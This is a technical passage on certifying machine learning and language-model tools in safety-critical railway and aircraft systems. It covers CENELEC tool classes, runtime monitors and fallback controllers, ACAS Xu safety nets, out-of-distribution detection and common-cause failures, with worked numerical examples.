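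CENELEC requires T2 and T3 tools to have a manual or specification that clearly defines their behaviour. This is awkward for language models too, because nobody can predict in detail what they will write. A project could at best specify a narrow task, such as producing a signal plan in a fixed format, and treat any other output as a failure that the checks must catch.

A tool that helps perform the system's function after deployment counts as software and does not qualify for this treatment. For example, a network that sets a controller's gains once, during development, can be a tool, but one that keeps adjusting them on a moving train is part of the safety function.

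### The draft amendment to EN 50716

The 2023 standard lists AI as "not recommended" in a table about software architecture. A draft amendment that CENELEC circulated in April 2026 states that the table concerns the architecture of functions that run in service. The table does not directly cover support tools or the work of producing source code and application data. Some developers could misread the entry as advice against using AI anywhere in a safety project.

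Under this wording, a developer could use a language model to write SIL 4 braking software without justifying the "not recommended" entry. The finished program would have to meet all the requirements for SIL 4, and the rules for T3 tools would apply to the language model. According to a new note, tools in all three classes can include AI.

It is hard to argue that the mention of application data also allows a trained network on the train, even if the developer calls the weights data and the training program a tool. The network would still determine how the train responds while it is running, so the table on the architecture of such functions would apply to it. The amendment also keeps the four challenges in clause C.3.3, including the one about verifying trained software.

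Much of the new guidance on tools concerns reproducibility. The vendor of a cloud-based tool may update the model or data behind it without the developer noticing. The draft asks developers to consider keeping local copies and to record the versions of the models, data sets and outside services the tool relies on. They may need the vendor's help to do this.

These records won't always make the output repeatable, since many language models generate text partly at random. A developer should therefore store the generated program itself and treat it as the source code. The program can then stay in service even if nobody can generate it again. Reproducibility matters more for a T2 tool that searches for faults, because its only output may be a message that it found none. An investigator who wants to know why the tool missed a fault will need the same version of the model and the same settings.

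The amendment was not final in the autumn of 2026. Comments on the draft were due by 26 June, and voting on CENELEC's draft closed in Serbia on 5 June. The Estonian catalogue lists CENELEC's amendment as a draft, and another catalogue gives 25 April 2027 as the expected publication date. National bodies would then have a year to adopt it. Until then, an assessor can read the 2023 table more strictly. However, CENELEC presents the change as a clarification with no new technical requirements, so a developer can reasonably argue that the existing table already has the same meaning.

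### Checks that share the model's mistakes

A check can only catch errors that its designers thought of. The rule for signals assumed a level track. On a downhill slope of 1%, gravity reduces the train's deceleration from 0.8 to about 0.7 metres per second squared, and the train needs about 1,140 metres to stop. Two signals 1,100 metres apart would pass the check, although the train could not stop between them. A model trained to fit in as many signals as the check allows would tend to produce such unsafe layouts, because closer spacing makes room for more signals.

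The check and the product may also share a mistake because they come from the same source. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write the braking program and its tests, and the model interprets a distance of 0.2 as meaning that the obstacle is far away. The program will then fail to brake for a close obstacle, but every test will pass because the tests contain the same mistake. Someone else should write the tests from the original requirement, as CENELEC already separates the validator from the designer and implementer.

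People may also check less carefully if the model is usually right. Suppose programmers make a mistake in 100 of 1,000 routines, and reviewers find 90% of them, which leaves ten. A model writing the same routines makes mistakes in only 50, but after months of good results the reviewers are less attentive and find only half. The finished software then contains 25 faults rather than ten. A project could watch for this by adding known faults to some of the code under review and counting how many the reviewers find. It would have to remove all the added faults before release.

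For many functions, such as recognising people on the track, the model yields no product that is easy to check. A network in an office could still help by mapping the signals from recordings of the line. Surveyors could check the map, and the train could carry it as a guide to where the signals are. But whether a signal is red or someone has stepped onto the track has to be recognised while the train is moving.

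## Covering what remains unverified with monitors and fallbacks

A network that has to run on the moving train and can't be fully verified can still be part of a safe system if something else keeps the train safe when the network fails. The engineer then claims little or no safety integrity for the network and assigns the safety requirement to a component developed under the existing standard. Clause 10 of TR 5469 describes such designs. The committee considers it better to build a system that can tolerate a failure than only to improve the AI, and holds that machine learning doesn't change the principles for designing such a system.

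### Switching to a simpler controller

In the simplex pattern, a complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is close to an unsafe state. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The simple controller can perform badly, for example by stopping a train every time it takes over, as long as it is safe. Only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller need the full integrity level, provided the complex controller can't interfere with them.

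The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a network drives a train to save energy, the signalling system reports how much clear track lies ahead, and the simple controller only applies the brakes. At 40 metres per second, with braking of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 1,000 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until 1,000 metres remained would act too late. If it checks once a second and the brakes take two seconds to work, the train could keep accelerating for three seconds. At 0.5 metres per second squared, it would cover 122 metres, reach 41.5 metres per second and need another 1,076 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when about 1,200 metres remain. More generally, the committee says that the monitor of a moving system must also ensure that the system can still reach a safe state.

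### Limiting what the network can do

A supervisor leaves the network in control but restricts its output. For the braking network, a useful supervisor would calculate the minimum safe demand from the speed, the distance and the performance of the brakes, then apply either that or the network's demand, whichever is higher. The network could brake earlier than necessary, perhaps for a smoother ride, but never too late. Only replacing negative demands with zero wouldn't be enough, because the train would still not brake.

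The committee warns against limits that are too tight. If the supervisor also capped the demand just above the minimum, the output would be almost the same as the supervisor's own, and the network would be unnecessary.

Fixed limits often don't suit systems that respond slowly, because the same command can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions for such systems. Engineers define a set of states that a conventional controller can always keep the system within, and permit a command only if the system will stay in that set. For the train, ignoring delays, the set contains every combination of speed v and clear distance D with D ≥ v²/(2 × 0.8). Such sets usually rule out some commands that would have been safe.

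### Keeping part of the original table

In ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a fallback can use a complete reference, the set of tables that the networks replace. These tables take up about 4 gigabytes in the standardised version. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found that the compressed early prototype was unsafe (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

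*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) keeps the networks but adds a "safety net", the part of the original table that covers situations where the networks can't be trusted. The paper treats the table as the requirement because it is already part of the industry standard.

1. They train the networks on the whole table. Developers normally avoid fitting the training data too closely, but here they want to, because the aim is to reproduce the table.
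2. They divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
3. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network's advice at every point matches the table's advice at one of the corners.
4. They put the boxes that fail this test into the safety net, along with their table entries.
5. In flight, a conventional check module finds the box that contains the current situation. If the box is in the safety net, the system uses the stored entries. Otherwise it uses the network.

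To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes to check. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, settled many of these in about 15 minutes per design. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, took 48 to 63 hours to check the rest.

In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advice, so the network must give that advice. In the other boxes, it may give the advice of any corner. This is reasonable where "weak left" borders on "strong left", but an assessor might want to look at any box with left-turn advice at one corner and right-turn advice at another.

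### How much memory the safety net saves

According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, one of the two chosen designs needed 122 megabytes for the networks and only 162 kilobytes for the safety net, while the other needed 218 megabytes and only 39 kilobytes. Even the larger design would be about one-eighteenth the size of the table.

The figures for the networks seem too high, since Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, gives 3 megabytes for the full set of 45. The figures for the safety net are too low for a complete system, because they cover only one pair of speeds. The table has 12 values for each aircraft's speed, giving 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of intervals. If each combination needed as many entries as this one, the 162 kilobytes would grow to about 20 megabytes, and other vertical separations would add more. Damour and colleagues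 say the speeds they chose are the worst case most of the time, but the safety net must also cover the exceptions.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one advising turns and the other advising climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every entry in the original tables and stored each entry that a network got wrong. The networks were right for 99.65% of entries on average in the first system and 97.77% in the second. Because the stored entries correct the networks' errors, each system is right for every entry, however inaccurate its networks are. This guarantee doesn't cover situations that fall between entries, where the system rounds to the nearest entry instead of interpolating between entries, as is done with the original tables.

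The two systems take up about 5 and 234 megabytes, which Christensen and colleagues compare with 4 gigabytes for the full ACAS X tables. But the simplified tables are much smaller. They have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million entries, so storing one byte of advice per entry would take 2.2 and 36.5 megabytes, each less than the corresponding network and safety net together. A more compact format could reduce the larger system to an estimated 20 megabytes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the guarantee holds, but it does not yet show that the method saves memory.

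### When the network becomes unnecessary

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without a neural network. A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree that stores identical branches only once. Large regions of the tables contain the same advice, so many branches are identical. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and its diagram gives the same advice as the table for every entry.

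They also compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those that require a turn. Each network is meant for only part of its table, and it is unclear from the published description whether the test was limited to that part, so the networks may match that part more closely than these figures indicate.

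The diagrams store only the final advice, while the original tables also store a score for each option. ACAS Xu needs these scores to choose a manoeuvre when several aircraft are nearby, so the diagrams work only for a single intruder. For that case, an engineer would find it hard to justify using a network and a safety net instead of an exact copy of the table's advice.

A fallback can also have faults. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against properties that researchers had previously tried to prove about the networks, and several did not hold for the tables. One property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The table violates this rule in some situations where the previous advice was already a right turn. The table may be right and the rule too simple, but someone has to decide which is the requirement, because a safety net can only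 make the system agree with the table.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor for a neural network that processes camera images has to use indirect signs of whether the network can be trusted, because no table lists the right answer for every image. One such sign is an input unlike the training data.

A monitor that checks each quantity separately against its permitted range can miss combinations that were absent from the training data. Suppose the training data contain fast approaches only in daylight and slow approaches only at night. A fast approach at night is within both ranges, but the network was never trained on one. TR 5469 therefore suggests statistical methods that look for anomalies in the whole input, but warns that adversarial examples make it hard to check inputs reliably.

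Networks also fail on familiar inputs. An input monitor would not flag v = 1 and d = 0.6 if the training data included that case, but a check on the output would catch the negative demand immediately. Other monitors use the network's own confidence, the activity of its neurons, or a second network trained to predict when the first is right. The committee cautions that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so developers have to check that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

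False alarms can make a good detector useless. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm for 5% of ordinary pictures. In 100,000 pictures, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. A train could not make an emergency stop for each of them. If the developer makes the detector less sensitive, it will miss more of the unfamiliar pictures.

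The committee tells developers to consider how well different monitors perform but sets no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms. A developer could measure these rates by, for example, leaving all pictures of snow out of the training data for both the network and the detector, then counting how many the detector flags. The result would apply to snow, but the detector might do much worse with a condition nobody has thought of.

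### Failures that defeat the model and the monitor together

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, both fail together with probability

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}.$$

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera they share. The monitor misses all of those failures and one in 100 of the others:

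$$10^{-3} \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 10^{-2}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

The system now fails about 11 times as often. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because the shared failures dominate.

| Share of the model's failures that also defeat the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the others | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
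| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 10,000 |

It is hard to measure how often the model and monitor fail together, because the model has to fail before a team can check whether the monitor detects it. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures, the team needs to observe about 300 failures and the monitor must catch them all. If the model fails once in 1,000 demands, observing that many failures takes about 300,000 demands. The team could induce failures artificially, but these may have different causes from the ones that occur in operation.

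The same problem affects several models that vote. TR 5469 describes independently trained models as unlikely to fail in the same cases, but a developer would have to demonstrate this. The committee suggests making shared failures rarer by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Different sensors would probably help most with low sun, since networks that share a camera all receive the same picture with the same glare. If the monitor is a learned model, the developer must justify that it is independent enough of the model it checks.

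The committee also allows developers to use verification, validation and simulation to argue that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. A simulation can only reproduce the causes someone has included in it, so this argument should count for less than measurements from real operation.

### Changes during service

After a network is frozen, the conditions around it still change, and this drift can make the network less reliable. Some changes, such as a dirty windscreen, may affect the monitor as well. TR 5469 recommends using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and recording data in the field where possible.

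When failures are rare, drift takes a long time to detect. If a network fails once in 1,000 demands and a change doubles that rate, the railway should expect two failures in the next 1,000 demands instead of one, which could easily happen by chance. Over 10,000 demands, it should expect 20 instead of 10, which would rarely happen by chance.

Somebody also has to identify the network's wrong answers. The railway could check the network's signal readings against the signalling system's own records. No such record exists for people on the track, so the railway might have to review recordings by hand or watch for a rise in the monitor's alarms. If the developer then retrains the network, any safety net has to be rebuilt, because the new weights will produce errors on different inputs.

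### When there is no safe fallback

A fallback needs a safe action and a reliable sign of when to take it. An aircraft in flight can't safely switch off, so it may have no such action. A train usually has one, because it can stop, but a network that detects people on the track gives no reliable sign when it fails. If it misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty track, so only another system that can detect people would reveal the error.

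Sometimes engineers can change the task. A railway can transmit the state of its signals to the train by conventional means, so that safety no longer depends on a camera reading them. People on the track don't carry transmitters, but a laser scanner can detect that something is there without recognising what it is. A scanner with a range of 100 metres would be little use at 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour). At 40 kilometres per hour, the train could stop in about 77 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes work. Fences and platform doors would also reduce how often the train has to detect anyone.

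If monitors and fallbacks are impractical, the network itself has to meet the safety requirement, and the developer can claim only the level of safety that statistical tests support. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often in the data than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk. This gives better evidence about those events, but the developer must then correct the overall error rate for their overrepresentation. For example, if a network misses 10% of people in wheelchairs and 1% of others, its error rate is 5.5% on test data with equal numbers of both. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the people it encounters in service, its error rate there is about 1.2%. An assessor should still ask for the separate rates for each group.

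When there is less evidence than the hazard requires, a better monitor can't make up for the missing evidence unless it has its own way of detecting people. The network is then in Class III for that function, and the railway has to keep people off the track by other means or run the trains slowly enough for a conventional sensor to protect them.
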